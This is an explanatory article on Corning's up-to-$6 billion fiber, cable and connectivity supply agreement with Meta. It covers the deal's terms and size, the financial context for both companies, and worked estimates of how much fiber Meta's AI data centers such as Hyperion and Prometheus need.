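# The Meta and Corning fiber supply agreement of January 2026

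## Corning, Meta and the use of optical fiber

On January 27, 2026, the American glassmaker Corning and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced a multiyear supply agreement worth up to $6 billion. Corning supplies optical fiber, cable and connectivity products for Meta's data centers in the United States (Corning, 2026). It is expanding its factories in North Carolina to make them.

A data center is a building full of computers that store data and run software for users elsewhere. Meta is a hyperscaler, a company that builds and runs data centers at the largest scale, like Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The newest data centers train and run AI models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many simple calculations at once. Training a leading model takes far more computing than one GPU can supply, so thousands of them share the work and repeatedly exchange partial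 results. Goldman (2026), in *A Meta deal just turned this 175-year-old company into a linchpin*, describes fiber linking tens of thousands of GPUs into what is effectively a single supercomputer.

### How a fiber carries data

An optical fiber is a hair-thin strand of very pure glass that carries data as pulses of light. A laser at one end turns an electrical signal into billions of pulses per second, and a light detector at the other end turns them back into an electrical signal. Data normally needs to travel both ways, so each end has a laser and a detector, usually together in one plug-in module called a transceiver.

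Light stays inside an optical fiber because the strand has two layers of glass. Light travels slightly more slowly in the inner layer, the core, than in the cladding around it. When light in the core meets the boundary at a shallow enough angle, all of it reflects back. In a common telecom fiber, the two speeds differ by only about a third of one percent, so the core holds only light traveling within about five degrees of its axis. This is enough to guide a pulse around gentle bends, but light leaks out at a sharp kink.

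Optical fiber can carry more data than copper cable, and over longer distances. Copper weakens a signal more as the data rate rises, and at the rates current AI hardware uses, a plain copper cable works over only a few meters. A fiber can carry the same traffic across a campus, or between cities with stronger equipment. Signals travel at about the same speed in fiber and good copper cable, roughly two thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. CNBC's article on the agreement, which Ubirata Online republished, described fiber as able to transmit data at "nearly the speed of light", which overstates its speed.

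### Where copper remains

Data centers now use copper only to deliver electric power and to carry data over the shortest links. Shay Boloor, a market strategist at Futurum Equities, told Goldman that "the power flows through copper, and the data flows through fiber". That is a fair description of the connections between racks, the cabinets that hold the servers, but much of the data inside a rack still flows through copper.

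Engineers distinguish two networks in an AI data center. The scale-up network connects the AI chips within a server or rack over very short, fast links, which are still mostly copper. The scale-out network connects servers or racks across the data center and needs fiber beyond a few meters. Meta's hardware has both. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's Catalina system, in which 72 GPUs in a pair of racks work as one accelerator. Each GPU also has two 400-gigabit-per-second network cards that connect it to the wider cluster.

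Fiber may eventually replace copper inside racks. Corning's chief executive, Wendell Weeks, told CNBC that this is inevitable once a rack holds hundreds of GPUs, and that moving photons takes between five and twenty times less power than moving electrons. Weeks has a commercial interest in promoting fiber, and the ratio cannot hold at every distance, since a laser and a detector draw power however short the link. His argument is stronger for larger racks because more chips mean longer links, and copper performs worse over longer distances.

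### Fiber, cable and connectivity products

The three kinds of product in the agreement have different uses. Bare fiber is too delicate to pull through a building, so manufacturers put it into optical cable, a jacketed bundle of a few to several thousand fibers. Outdoors, cable usually runs through buried pipes called conduits. Burying another conduit is slow and expensive, so buyers value cable that fits more fibers into an existing one.

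Connectivity products are the connectors, pre-terminated assemblies and panels that join fibers to each other and to equipment. In the type of fiber that telecom networks use, the light-carrying core is only about nine thousandths of a millimeter wide, and the cores of two joined fibers have to line up almost exactly or light escapes. Technicians can make these joints one by one on site, but a pre-terminated assembly arrives with its connectors attached, so the crew only has to plug it in. Panels gather the ends of many cables in one spot, where staff can rearrange the connections later.

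Contour, Corning's newest cable design for AI, fits twice as many fibers into a standard conduit and replaces a set of 16 connectors with one, according to the CNBC article on Ubirata Online. A customer might buy the cable and connectors together because the cable saves space and the connector reduces handling.

The industry measures its output in fiber miles. A fiber mile is one mile of a single fiber, so a mile of cable with 1,000 fibers contains 1,000 fiber miles. Weeks told CNBC that Meta's data center in Louisiana alone will need 8 million miles of fiber, which would be 8,000 miles of 1,000-fiber cable. Those 8 million miles equal about 0.6 percent of all the fiber Corning has ever made, a total that Mike O'Day, who runs the company's fiber business, put at a little over 1.3 billion miles.

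### Corning

Corning, based in Corning, New York, turned 175 in 2026. It made the glass for Thomas Edison's light bulbs in the late 1870s and later made Pyrex cookware, television screens, spacecraft windows and vaccine vials. It has supplied the cover glass for the iPhone since 2007.

Corning's place in telecommunications goes back to 1970, when it made the first glass fiber with losses low enough for long-distance communication. Until then, glass had absorbed or scattered too much light, since even glass that looks clear in a window lets almost no light through over a long enough path. Engineers measure the loss in decibels, and their target in the 1960s was 20 decibels per kilometer, which leaves 1 percent of the light after one kilometer. The Corning researchers Robert Maurer, Donald Keck and Peter Schultz reduced the loss to about 17 decibels, which leaves 2 percent. Good fiber today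 loses about 0.2 decibels per kilometer, so 1 percent of the light remains after about 100 kilometers.

Fiber made Corning a leading company of the internet boom, then cost it more than 90 percent of its stock market value in the dot-com crash. The company kept the fiber business, which is now its largest. In AlphaStreet's *Corning Incorporated (GLW) Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), chief financial officer Ed Schlesinger reported core sales of $16.4 billion for 2025, up 13 percent. Core sales are Corning's own measure, which adjusts sales under standard US accounting rules for currency movements and other items. Optical communications contributed $6.3 billion, up 35 percent, and the segment's net income rose 71 percent to $1 billion. The rest of core sales came from display glass, phone covers, car parts, laboratory products and solar materials.

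Corning's optical business consists of Enterprise Networks, which covers sales for use inside data centers and other private networks, and Carrier Networks, which covers sales to telecom companies. In 2025 enterprise sales grew 61 percent, carrier sales grew 15 percent, and the business as a whole grew 35 percent. These rates imply that enterprise sales rose from about $2 billion in 2024 to a little over $3 billion in 2025. They also imply carrier sales of roughly $3 billion in 2025, so enterprise sales, which were clearly smaller in 2024, had caught up.

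On these figures, the enterprise side made up about half of Corning's optical sales in 2025 and a fifth of its total sales. Schlesinger said that sales to hyperscale data centers grew significantly faster than the 61 percent for enterprise as a whole. He attributed most of the growth on the carrier side to sales for connecting data centers with one another. Weeks told CNBC in January 2026 that he expected the hyperscalers to be Corning's biggest customers the following year.

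### Meta's building plans and spending

In November 2025, Meta committed to spend $600 billion in the United States by 2028 on data centers and the infrastructure they require. When it signed with Corning, its plans covered 30 data centers, 26 of them in the United States. It has since announced more. In July 2026, it said it would invest over 13 billion Canadian dollars (US$9.1 billion) in its first AI data center in Canada. The site will be Meta's largest outside the United States, according to Associated Press' *Meta plans billions for first AI data center in Canada* (2026). Corning announced the agreement as being for US data centers, so the Canadian site falls outside it.

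Capital spending, the money a company puts into buildings and equipment, is a firmer measure of the pace than a multiyear pledge. When it reported results on October 21, 2026, Meta narrowed its capital spending forecast for the year to between $135 billion and $145 billion, raising the low end from $130 billion. Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, reported that Meta spent $34.9 billion in the third quarter, up from $19.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025. The quarter's spending was more than twice Corning's annual sales. Meta's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell to minus $2.1 billion for the quarter, from $10.6 billion a year earlier.

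Meta declined to give a spending figure for 2027, saying only that it expects to keep investing heavily in its core business and new AI projects, the Chinese business news service 第一财经 reported in *Meta将资本支出预期上调50亿美元* (2026). The $600 billion pledge suggests a steep increase. If the count began in 2026, spending at the middle of this year's range would leave about $460 billion for 2027 and 2028, or $230 billion a year, and more if part of this year's money goes abroad. This is only a rough estimate because it depends heavily on how Meta counts spending toward the pledge. Analysts expect spending across the sector to keep rising. Melissa Otto of S&P Global's Visible Alpha put technology companies' infrastructure spending at $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027.

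Prometheus in Ohio and Hyperion in Louisiana, two of the largest sites in Meta's plans, will contain Corning cable from the new agreement. Companies now describe sites like these by the electric power they can use, and one gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

Prometheus, in New Albany, Ohio, is a one-gigawatt site and the further along of the two. Two years ago it was a conventional data center that handled web traffic. By October 2026 Meta had finished the first phase of the conversion and used it to train its Muse models. Lee and colleagues counted hundreds of thousands of GPUs there, in several kinds of buildings connected by miles of fiber, including temporary-style structures that were put up quickly. Meta plans to have about one million GPUs at the site, all working in lockstep. In a large training job, a fault on one machine can slow or stop the rest.

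Hyperion, in Richland Parish in northeast Louisiana, is much larger and much less complete. Meta presented it in December 2024 as a $10 billion project of 4 million square feet with more than two gigawatts of capacity. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in July 2025 that it would eventually reach five gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Meta expands colossal Hyperion AI supercluster plans to 5GW* (2026). CNBC already used the five-gigawatt figure in its January 2026 coverage of the Corning agreement. On July 13, 2026, Meta formally committed more than $50 billion to a project of nearly 10 million square feet with five gigawatts of IT capacity, meaning power for the computers themselves, according to *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*, from the state agency Louisiana Economic Development.

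In 2025 Meta formed a joint venture with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital to finance Hyperion. Meta sold roughly 80 percent of the data center, according to *Meta’s AI data center cost went from $10 billion to $50 billion* (Lake, 2026). Hyperion's cost is therefore a poor measure of what Meta itself will pay for construction.

Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana had not yet opened on July 28, 2026, when Crowe (2026) reported on its effects on the local economy in *Northeast Louisiana seeing early benefits from Meta construction*. It is expected to be fully complete in 2036, according to 李 in *Meta再砸400亿美元，加码路易斯安那州数据中心*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. On that schedule, construction would continue for about six years after the end of Meta's commitment to Corning, which runs through 2030.

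## What the agreement says and how large it is

The contract between Corning and Meta is private. Public information about it comes mainly from the press release of January 27, 2026, an interview that Corning's chief executive, Wendell Weeks, gave to CNBC, and Corning's call with analysts the next morning. US securities rules generally don't require a company to publish an ordinary supply contract unless its business substantially depends on that contract.

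### The published terms

In its press release, Corning calls the agreement "multi-year" but gives no start or end date. Weeks told CNBC that Meta had committed to paying up to $6 billion through 2030, according to a copy of the article on Ubirata Online. Other outlets took the date from CNBC, including Reuters, whose story on LexisNexis, *Meta, Corning sign deal worth up to $6 billion for fibre-optic cables*, otherwise refers only to "the next several years". Weeks is in a position to know, but his date is for the payments, and the contract itself could end earlier or later.

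The agreement covers Corning's latest generation of optical fiber, cable and connectivity products, designed for the density and scale of AI data centers. News reports often called this cable, but the $6 billion also includes connectors and pre-terminated assemblies. Corning did not name the products, but Weeks told analysts that the company was adding capacity for its new high-density products, which suggests the Contour range. Corning's annual report for 2025, *Form 10-K*, describes a Contour fiber that is 40 percent smaller and forms the basis of its denser cable. Newer designs will probably exist by 2030, and neither company has said whether Meta can switch to them on the same terms.

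The products are for data centers in the United States, but the companies have not published any requirement that Corning make them there. Weeks said that this agreement and similar ones would give customers "secure US origin production" of Corning's most advanced products, and the company makes fiber and cable in North Carolina. But its annual report lists its factories for connectors and other hardware in Texas, Mexico, Germany, Poland and China, so some of the connectivity products could come from abroad.

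Meta is also the anchor customer for the expansion of Corning's cable plant in Hickory, North Carolina, meaning the buyer whose commitment justifies building new capacity. On the call, Weeks used the term more broadly, for the expansion of Corning's operations across the state. CNBC reported that Corning was also expanding the Hickory plant for Nvidia, OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

It is also unclear how much of the expansion depended on Meta. Corning had already announced an investment at Hickory in October 2025, according to Lightwave's *Corning inks $6B fiber data center deal with Meta*. Jack Gold, an analyst at J.Gold Associates, said in Fierce Network's *What you need to know about Corning’s new $6B Meta deal* that the agreement was not Corning's only reason to expand, but gave it a good "excuse" to announce the expansion.

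### Why $6 billion is a ceiling

Under the agreement as announced, Meta would pay Corning "up to $6 billion". The press release would still be accurate if Meta bought only $3 billion of products by 2030. Corning also calls the deal a "commitment", which suggests that part of the amount is binding, but "up to" doesn't specify how much. The guaranteed minimum matters more than the maximum to a company deciding whether to build a factory.

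Several headlines, including those in Lightwave and Fierce Network, gave the deal's value as $6 billion without "up to", although Lightwave included the qualifier in its first sentence. Outlook Business' *Meta Goes All in on AI Data Centers* reported that Meta had committed to pay the full amount, citing CNBC, whose article had said "up to". Corning (2026) still described the agreement as "up-to-$6 billion" in its first-quarter results, three months after the announcement.

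The figure also does not show how much extra business Corning gained. Meta was already a customer, and neither company has said how much of the $6 billion replaces orders Meta would have placed anyway. The companies also have not said whether Meta can buy more from Corning outside the agreement.

### What the companies have kept private

The most important missing number is the minimum purchase. Jeff Heynen of the research firm Dell'Oro Group told Fierce Network that the agreement sounded like earlier ones in which AT&T and Verizon agreed to buy a certain amount each year. A commentary in IEEE ComSoc's *Fiber Optic Boost* describes it as a take-or-pay style agreement, in which Meta would pay for a minimum quantity whether or not it took delivery. Both descriptions are plausible but come from outsiders. When an analyst asked how Corning and its customers were splitting the cost of new capacity,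 Weeks replied that the company typically does not disclose the details of specific agreements.

The prices are also private, so nobody outside the two companies can convert $6 billion into fiber miles or tell which side gains if the market price of fiber changes before 2030.

There is no public delivery schedule. Gold estimated that Corning would need one to three years to build new facilities, which would put more of the deliveries in the later years. Weeks gave a similar timetable for other large agreements that Corning was then concluding, whose financial effect he expected to begin in 2027 and build through 2028. Meta's agreement, like those, relies on new capacity.

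Neither company has said that the agreement is exclusive. Under the published terms, Meta can still buy from Corning's main competitors in optical products, which Corning lists as Amphenol, Fujikura, Sumitomo and Prysmian, and Corning can sell to Meta's rivals. Weeks did say that Corning would dedicate capacity to other major customers "as well", which implies that it has set some aside for Meta.

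Whether Meta made a prepayment is also unknown. Goldman wrote in Fortune that Meta was helping to fund the Hickory expansion, but the press release does not mention this. Weeks told analysts that Corning's agreements include tools such as prepayments and strict long-term commitments, but did not say which applied to Meta.

Corning's financial filings report the total that customers have paid in advance. These deposits rose from $1.1 billion to $1.5 billion during 2025, and Corning received $490 million that year for new contracts. Most of the increase came just before the Meta announcement. PortfolioSavvy's *Contract with Customer, Liability, Noncurrent of CORNING INC /NY* shows long-term deposits rising from $887 million at the end of September to $1,335 million at the end of December. Some of this money could be from Meta, if it paid before the announcement, or from Apple, which had committed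 $2.5 billion to Corning in August for phone and watch glass.

Deposits then fell to about $1.3 billion in the quarter of the announcement. Corning's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the three months to March 31 reports that the company recognized $186 million of earlier deposits, enough to explain the whole decline. Corning therefore probably did not receive a large new payment from Meta in those months.

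In the following quarter, an unnamed customer paid Corning a $1.0 billion deposit. According to Corning's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the three months to June 30, that customer's supply agreement runs to the end of 2029. The customer also received warrants, which are rights to buy Corning shares at a set price. The deposit probably came from a customer other than Meta, because Meta's payments run through 2030 and neither Meta nor Corning has mentioned warrants in connection with their agreement.

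### The size for each company

If Meta buys the full $6 billion, its purchases will average $1.2 billion a year from 2026 through 2030. If nearly all of them come after new capacity is available, in 2027 through 2030, the average for those four years will be about $1.5 billion.

The closest comparison is Corning's existing sales to hyperscalers, which were roughly $2 billion in 2025. Weeks and chief financial officer Ed Schlesinger said on the call that enterprise sales that year were a little over $3 billion, about two thirds of it from hyperscalers, according to AlphaStreet's transcript.

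| Compared with | Amount | At $1.2 billion a year | At $1.5 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corning's hyperscaler sales, 2025 | about $2 billion | 60% | 75% |
| Corning's optical sales, 2025 | $6.3 billion | 19% | 24% |
| Corning's core sales, 2025 | $16.4 billion | 7% | 9% |
| Meta's capital spending, 2026 (middle of forecast) | $140 billion | 0.9% | 1.1% |

These are large amounts for Corning, although its hyperscaler business is growing so fast that 2025 will soon be a poor basis for comparison. Schlesinger said that hyperscaler sales grew almost twice as fast in 2025 as the whole enterprise business, which grew 60 percent. Hyperscaler sales must therefore have been around $900 million in 2024. They were roughly $600 million in 2023, since Lightwave put the whole enterprise business at $1.3 billion that year, with almost half of it in hyperscale data centers. If Meta buys the maximum,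 its purchases in an average year of the agreement would exceed everything Corning sold to hyperscalers in 2024.

The cost is small for Meta. At the midpoint of its 2026 capital spending forecast, Meta would spend $6 billion about every 16 days. Even in 2025, $1.2 billion would have been less than 2 percent of the $72 billion that Meta planned to invest in AI, according to Neowin's *Meta knocks Corning's door to source a key ingredient*. These ratios are approximate, partly because a joint venture owns the Hyperion site and some of the fiber may not count as Meta's own capital spending.

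Fiber's low cost helps explain why Meta would sign. A higher fiber price would barely change the cost of a data center, while a shortage of fiber could leave far more expensive GPUs idle. Shay Boloor of Futurum Equities told Goldman that data center investors feared shortages would appear once they moved past construction.

### Testing an analyst's estimate

Boloor also expected Corning's annual revenue from Meta to roughly double, from under half a billion dollars to nearly a billion, once the expanded plant was running fully. Goldman's wording leaves unclear whether the lower figure is what Meta was already buying or what the agreement would bring in its early years.

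On either reading, Boloor's numbers add up to less than the $6 billion ceiling. If Corning's sales to Meta are $500 million in 2026, $750 million in 2027 and $1 billion in each of the next three years, they total $4.25 billion. Even $1 billion in all five years would total only $5 billion. If sales started at $500 million in 2026 and rose by the same amount each year, they would have to reach $1.9 billion in 2030 to total $6 billion. Boloor's estimate therefore fits an agreement in which Meta buys much less than the maximum.

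Boloor's starting figure of half a billion dollars is harder to check. It would have been a quarter of Corning's hyperscaler sales in 2025, a believable share for one of several large buyers. In its annual report, Corning attributes 28 percent of its 2025 optical sales, about $1.76 billion, to two unnamed customers, an average of $880 million each. If Meta was one of the two, it may already have been buying more than Boloor assumed, but either customer could have been a telecom company.

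### Where the sales appear, and Meta's share of supply

Schlesinger told analysts that Corning will record all sales under the agreement in Enterprise Networks because Meta buys directly from the company. If a telecom company such as Lumen buys Corning fiber to connect data centers over long distances, the sale counts as carrier business, even if a hyperscaler uses the connection. So Corning's total sales of fiber that serves Meta could be larger than its direct sales to Meta.

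UBS analyst Joshua Spector asked on the call whether Meta would now take a larger share of Corning's output than other customers. Weeks answered that Corning was concluding several agreements of similar size with other major customers, and that he expected total output to grow more than customers' shares of it to change. Corning had signed two of these agreements by the end of April, both with hyperscalers. This supports his answer, though the actual shares will depend on how much each customer buys.

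Spector then asked whether the agreement would win Corning business from competitors or mainly secure growth that analysts already expected. Weeks said the new products were raising demand for Corning's goods relative to other suppliers', but that he was not sure how it would work out. Investors therefore can't tell from his answer how much of the $6 billion to add to their earlier forecasts.

### The stock market's reaction

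Corning's shares rose 15.6 percent on the day of the announcement (Total Telecom, *Meta and Corning sign 6bn fibre deal to connect data centres*), to $110.47. Lightwave noted that this was just below the record of $113.10 from September 1, 2000, near the peak of the dot-com boom. Adjusted for inflation, the shares were still worth much less than they were then. The stock had already gained more than 75 percent in the year before the announcement, according to CNBC.

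Corning had about 858 million shares outstanding, so the day's rise added nearly $13 billion to its market value, more than twice the maximum revenue from the agreement. Corning's optical business earned a net margin of about 17 percent in 2025. At that rate, $6 billion of sales would produce around $1 billion of profit over the whole period.

Investors were probably betting that other hyperscalers would follow Meta. Boloor told Goldman that day that he would not be surprised if Microsoft made a similar deal. Weeks did not tell analysts about the other agreements until the next morning.

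## Why AI data centers need so much fiber

### A second network among the chips

Much of the fiber in Meta's new AI data centers is in the back-end network, which links the GPUs to one another. Older, conventional data centers do not have this network, which Weeks described to CNBC as a "whole separate network", according to Ubirata Online. Both kinds of data center have a front-end network, which carries users' requests to the servers and the answers back, along with traffic between servers. In a conventional data center, each server works largely on its own, so a slow connection delays only the requests that pass through it.

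Training creates most of the need. In a common arrangement, each GPU processes its own share of the training data and calculates corrections to the model's parameters, the numbers it learns. The GPUs then average these corrections before starting the next step. For a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, one set of corrections is 200 gigabytes. In a standard exchange, each GPU sends almost twice that much, which takes about four seconds at 800 gigabits per second and more than half a minute at 100 gigabits per second. Engineers shorten the wait by splitting the model among GPUs and by calculating while data is moving, but expensive chips still sit idle whenever the network is too slow.

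Running a finished model usually puts less load on the network than training it. A large model does not fit in one GPU's memory, so several GPUs share it and exchange intermediate results for every word or part of a word they produce. The heaviest of this traffic can stay inside a rack. Keizer (2026) argues in *Inside the AI Rack* that serving many users also requires links between racks. Keizer is a technical adviser at AFL, which makes optical cable and sells it to data centers.

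AI traffic is also harder to spread evenly. Ordinary networks use a formula to assign each stream of data to a path, which works well when thousands of small streams average out. Training produces a few very large, long-lasting streams, and two of them can end up on the same link while other links are nearly empty. Meta's *Disaggregated Scheduled Fabric* (2025) describes one solution, in which switches cut the data into small cells, send them over all available paths and reassemble them at the far end. Uneven loads had previously affected how much spare capacity Meta had to build, so better balancing probably saves some fiber.

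### Meta's network, tier by tier

In the design Meta describes, racks of GPUs connect to rack switches, and a layer of fabric switches connects the rack switches to one another. Meta builds two identical copies of this network, called planes, to fit more GPUs into one zone. Spine switches then join four zones into a network of about 18,000 GPUs, enough to fill a data center building, with 800 gigabits per second for each GPU.

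Up to this point the network is non-blocking, meaning that every tier can pass on as much data as it receives from below, so all the GPUs can send at full speed at once. Most ordinary networks have less capacity toward the top because their servers rarely all send at the same time. A non-blocking network needs as much capacity between its upper tiers as between its lower ones, which is a large part of why it uses so much fiber.

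Another tier connects five of these networks, for a total of about 92,000 GPUs. Meta gave this tier less capacity, so the GPUs in a building can produce 4.5 times as much traffic as the links out of it can carry. Meta considers this sufficient because it divides training jobs so that little of their traffic leaves the building.

Meta's Prometheus site also uses a newer three-tier design built from simpler Ethernet switches, according to Meta's *OCP Summit 2025* (2025). A further layer connects these building networks to each other and links whole regions. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) puts the capacity between a pair of regions at 16 to 48 petabits per second, or 16,000 to 48,000 terabits. Long-distance equipment sends many colors of light through the same fiber, and a pair of fibers can carry roughly 50 terabits per second, so each pair of regions would need about 320 to 960 fiber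 pairs. In the Fiber Broadband Association's *AI Data Center Boom Brings Massive Fiber Multipliers* (2026), Helen Xenos of the network equipment maker Ciena similarly estimated that AI clusters need hundreds of fibers between facilities.

Limited electric power is one reason the network has to cover such distances. Power limits force Meta to spread GPUs widely within a data center, Converge Digest reported. According to a separate Converge Digest article, Meta emptied five neighboring data centers to get enough power and cooling for a cluster of 129,000 GPUs, and it dug new trenches for fiber and quadrupled the network's capacity. Meta next plans to connect regions hundreds of kilometers apart, according to Fierce Network's *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics*.

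### A worked example

Meta describes switches with 64 ports, each running at 800 gigabits per second. In a three-tier, non-blocking network of these switches, those in the bottom and middle tiers use half their ports for links down and half for links up, so each bottom switch serves 32 GPUs. A group of 32 bottom switches and 32 middle switches serves 1,024 GPUs. Each top switch can connect 64 such groups, so the whole network can serve 64 × 1,024 = 65,536 GPUs.

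To be non-blocking, the network needs one link per GPU between the bottom and middle tiers and another between the middle and top tiers, for a total of 131,072 links between switches. At eight fibers per link, the network contains 1,048,576 fibers. If each is 100 meters long, they add up to about 105,000 kilometers, or 65,000 fiber miles.

The number of fibers per link depends on the transceiver. Corning's *NVIDIA NVL72 GB200/GB300 Systems*, a cabling guide, lists two main types for single-mode fiber, which has a very narrow core. A 400-gigabit DR4 transceiver needs eight fibers, one for each of the four data streams it sends and the four it receives. An FR4 transceiver needs only two, because it combines the four streams in each direction on one fiber as different colors of light. An 800-gigabit port usually holds a pair of either type, so it needs 16 fibers with DR4 or four with FR4. The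 example assumes eight fibers per link, so with Meta's 800-gigabit ports it would give twice as much fiber for DR4 and half as much for FR4.

### Testing the 8-million-mile figure

Weeks said that Meta's Louisiana site, Hyperion, would need 8 million miles of fiber, about 120 times the total in the example, but the site will also have far more GPUs. Keizer says a 72-GPU rack uses about 120 kilowatts, so the five gigawatts of computing power planned for Hyperion could run about 3 million GPUs, or 46 times as many as in the example.

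A second parallel network would double the fiber between switches. It is reasonable to assume one, since Meta's design has two planes and each GPU in its Catalina system has two network cards. The example also leaves out the links from the GPUs to the bottom switches, for which Meta has introduced DR4 transceivers. Two of these links would add 16 fibers per GPU, though most would be short.

The links between buildings are fewer but longer. In Meta's published design, each group of equipment that handles traffic leaving a building has about 2,000 ports of 800 gigabits per second. With FR4 transceivers, each group needs about 8,200 fibers. The table assumes one group for every 18,432 GPUs.

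| Part of the network | Assumed length of each fiber | Fiber miles |
|---|---|---|
| Links between switches, first network | 100 meters | 3.0 million |
| Links between switches, second network | 100 meters | 3.0 million |
| Links from GPUs to switches | 30 meters | 0.9 million |
| Links between buildings | 1 kilometer | 0.8 million |
| Total | | 7.7 million |

Spare fibers and the front-end network could easily account for the remaining 0.3 million miles. But the close match is partly luck, because several of the assumptions could be far off. If Meta used FR4 transceivers for all the links between switches, the first two rows would shrink from 6 million miles to 1.5 million. If those links also averaged 300 meters instead of 100, the two rows would total 4.5 million. Such an average is possible in very large buildings, since Meta's newest FR4 transceivers for use inside data centers reach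 500 meters. Future GPUs will probably also use more power each, so there would be fewer of them.

Weeks's figure of 8 million miles is therefore plausible for the full five-gigawatt site. For the two gigawatts in Meta's original plan, the same assumptions give only about 3 million miles. Some of the 8 million miles may not be covered by the current agreement, since construction is due to continue for years after Meta's commitment to Corning ends.

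Each cable holds many fibers, so the length of cable is much smaller than the length of fiber. The estimated 8 million fiber miles would fit in about 2,300 miles of 3,456-fiber cable. Keith Sullivan of AFL said in the Fiber Broadband Association's *Fiber's Uniqueness Inside the Data Center* (2026) that operators run several 6,912-fiber cables between AI buildings. Using those cables would reduce the length to about 1,160 miles. But most of the fiber in the estimate is inside buildings, where many cables are smaller, so the true figure is probably well above 2,300 miles. One of the product lines in Corning's guide has 8 to 288 fibers per cable, and even with 288 fibers in every cable, the site would need almost 28,000 miles of cable.

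Stokel-Walker (2026) wrote in *Corning*, an article in TIME, that the whole $6 billion contract would supply enough cable to circle the equator 320 times. The equator is about 24,900 miles long, so that is about 8 million miles, the same figure Weeks gave for Louisiana alone. TIME's figure is probably a mistake, because the agreement also covers Prometheus and other US sites. The comparison also treats fiber as cable. With 3,456 fibers in each cable, 8 million miles of fiber makes about 2,300 miles of cable, which would reach less than a tenth of the way around the equator.

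### Do AI racks need 36 times more fiber?

The most widely repeated figure for AI's fiber needs comes from STL, an Indian maker of optical fiber and cable. FII News' *AI, Data Centres and Optical Fibre form holy trinity of future connectivity* (2024) reported STL's estimate that data centers full of GPUs would need 36 times more fiber than racks of CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary servers. STL was then promoting new products for AI data centers, which it hoped would bring in a quarter of its revenue within three years. Its managing director, Ankit Agarwal, gave the same figure in CIOTechOutlook's *India to expand AI Data Centers with 5.2 Lakh GPUs by 2026* (2024).

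The wording compares a data center with a rack, which makes little sense if taken literally. Rahul Puri, who runs STL's optical business, used almost the same wording in Fierce Network's *Fiber vendors strategize for huge demand from AI in 2026*. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers require 36 times more fiber* also reported the claim, but its headline compared whole data centers with one another.

STL's figure of 36 is believable as a comparison between racks. Sullivan said that just over 1,000 fibers come out of an Nvidia rack, compared with 30 to 40 from an ordinary server rack, so the Nvidia rack has roughly 25 to 33 times as many. His Nvidia figure is consistent with 72 GPUs using 16 fibers each, or 1,152 fibers. STL may have reached its estimate by dividing 1,152 by 32, a typical number for an ordinary rack, which gives exactly 36.

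The difference is much smaller for a row of racks, because AI racks use so much power that a row holds only about ten, while a conventional row might hold 30. By Sullivan's numbers, the AI row has a little over 10,000 fibers and the conventional row has 900 to 1,200, so the AI row has about 8 to 11 times as many. The difference is smaller still per kilowatt. An AI rack at 120 kilowatts has about eight fibers per kilowatt, and a conventional rack at 10 kilowatts has three or four, so AI needs only two to three times as much fiber for the same amount of power.

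Other estimates vary with what is being compared. John McGirr, who heads Corning's optical fiber and cable division, told Fierce Network that a 72-GPU system needs 16 times more fiber than a traditional cloud switch rack. Sullivan put the increase inside the whole building at 10 to 20 times, and Duane Robbins, who directs Corning's multicore fiber program, put it at 10 times. The cabling manufacturer CommScope found that the volume of cable inside and between cabinets had grown at least four to eight times over previous networks. ICT Today (2026) put the fiber count at two to 10 times that of the previous generation of hyperscale sites.

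Most of these numbers come from companies that sell fiber or cable. Sullivan's are the most useful because they include fiber counts as well as the multiple, so readers can check the comparison. For a building that switches from cloud computing to AI, a roughly tenfold increase is easier to defend than a 36-fold one.

### Denser cable

Corning developed its Contour products to fit this much fiber into limited space, and Weeks's name is on the Contour patent. He told CNBC that Corning began work on its AI products more than five years earlier, after a leader in generative AI, whom he did not name, warned him how much computing the field would need.

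The standard fiber that the Fiber Broadband Association uses for comparison is 242 microns wide, or about a quarter of a millimeter, including its protective coating. The fiber in Corning's Contour Flow cable is 190 microns wide, and that difference alone would allow about 1.6 times as many strands in the same space. To fit twice as many, as Corning advertises, the cable must also waste less space between the fibers or in its jacket.

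The greater density is most valuable outdoors. Robbins told the association that the available ducts in Northern Virginia, a major data center hub, were quickly filling up. Inside a building, replacing 16 connectors with one matters more because technicians have fewer parts to clean, plug in and test. Weeks told analysts that the new products cost significantly less to install, according to AlphaStreet.

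Corning is also working on fiber with four cores inside a single strand of the usual glass diameter. In March 2026 Corning, AFL, Sumitomo Electric and TeraHop announced a common specification for it. Corning calculates that four-core fiber needs 75 percent fewer cables and connectors than the same number of cores in single-core fibers. For now, it needs an extra device at each end to connect each core to its own ordinary fiber, and Corning expects wider adoption to take two to three years. If Meta adopts four-core fiber, its sites could need fewer fiber miles even as their network capacity grows.

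### Copper and fiber inside the rack

The estimates so far leave out the scale-up network, where copper still carries most of the data. NVIDIA's *Gearing Up for the Gigawatt Data Center Age* describes a rack with more than 5,000 copper cables that together carry 130 terabytes per second. That is about 1.8 terabytes per second for each of the rack's 72 GPUs, or nine times the capacity of the two network cards on a Catalina GPU, counting traffic in both directions.

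According to Keizer, copper links running at 100 to 200 gigabits per second can reach only about two meters. Designers therefore have to pack the GPUs tightly together and remove an enormous amount of heat from a small space. With fiber, a scale-up network could extend over several less crowded racks.

Weeks expects the switch to fiber to come once links pass the "electrical to optical frontier". Lightwave's *Corning sees growth opportunities in the hyperscaler data center’s scale-up segment* (2025) quoted him placing it at about 100 gigabits per second "per meter". He probably meant the data rate multiplied by the distance, because fiber becomes more attractive as either increases. By that measure, the copper links that Keizer describes are already two to four times past the frontier and still work. This does not refute Weeks, who was describing the point where fiber becomes the better choice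 on cost and performance, but it suggests that the industry will not switch as soon as links reach that point.

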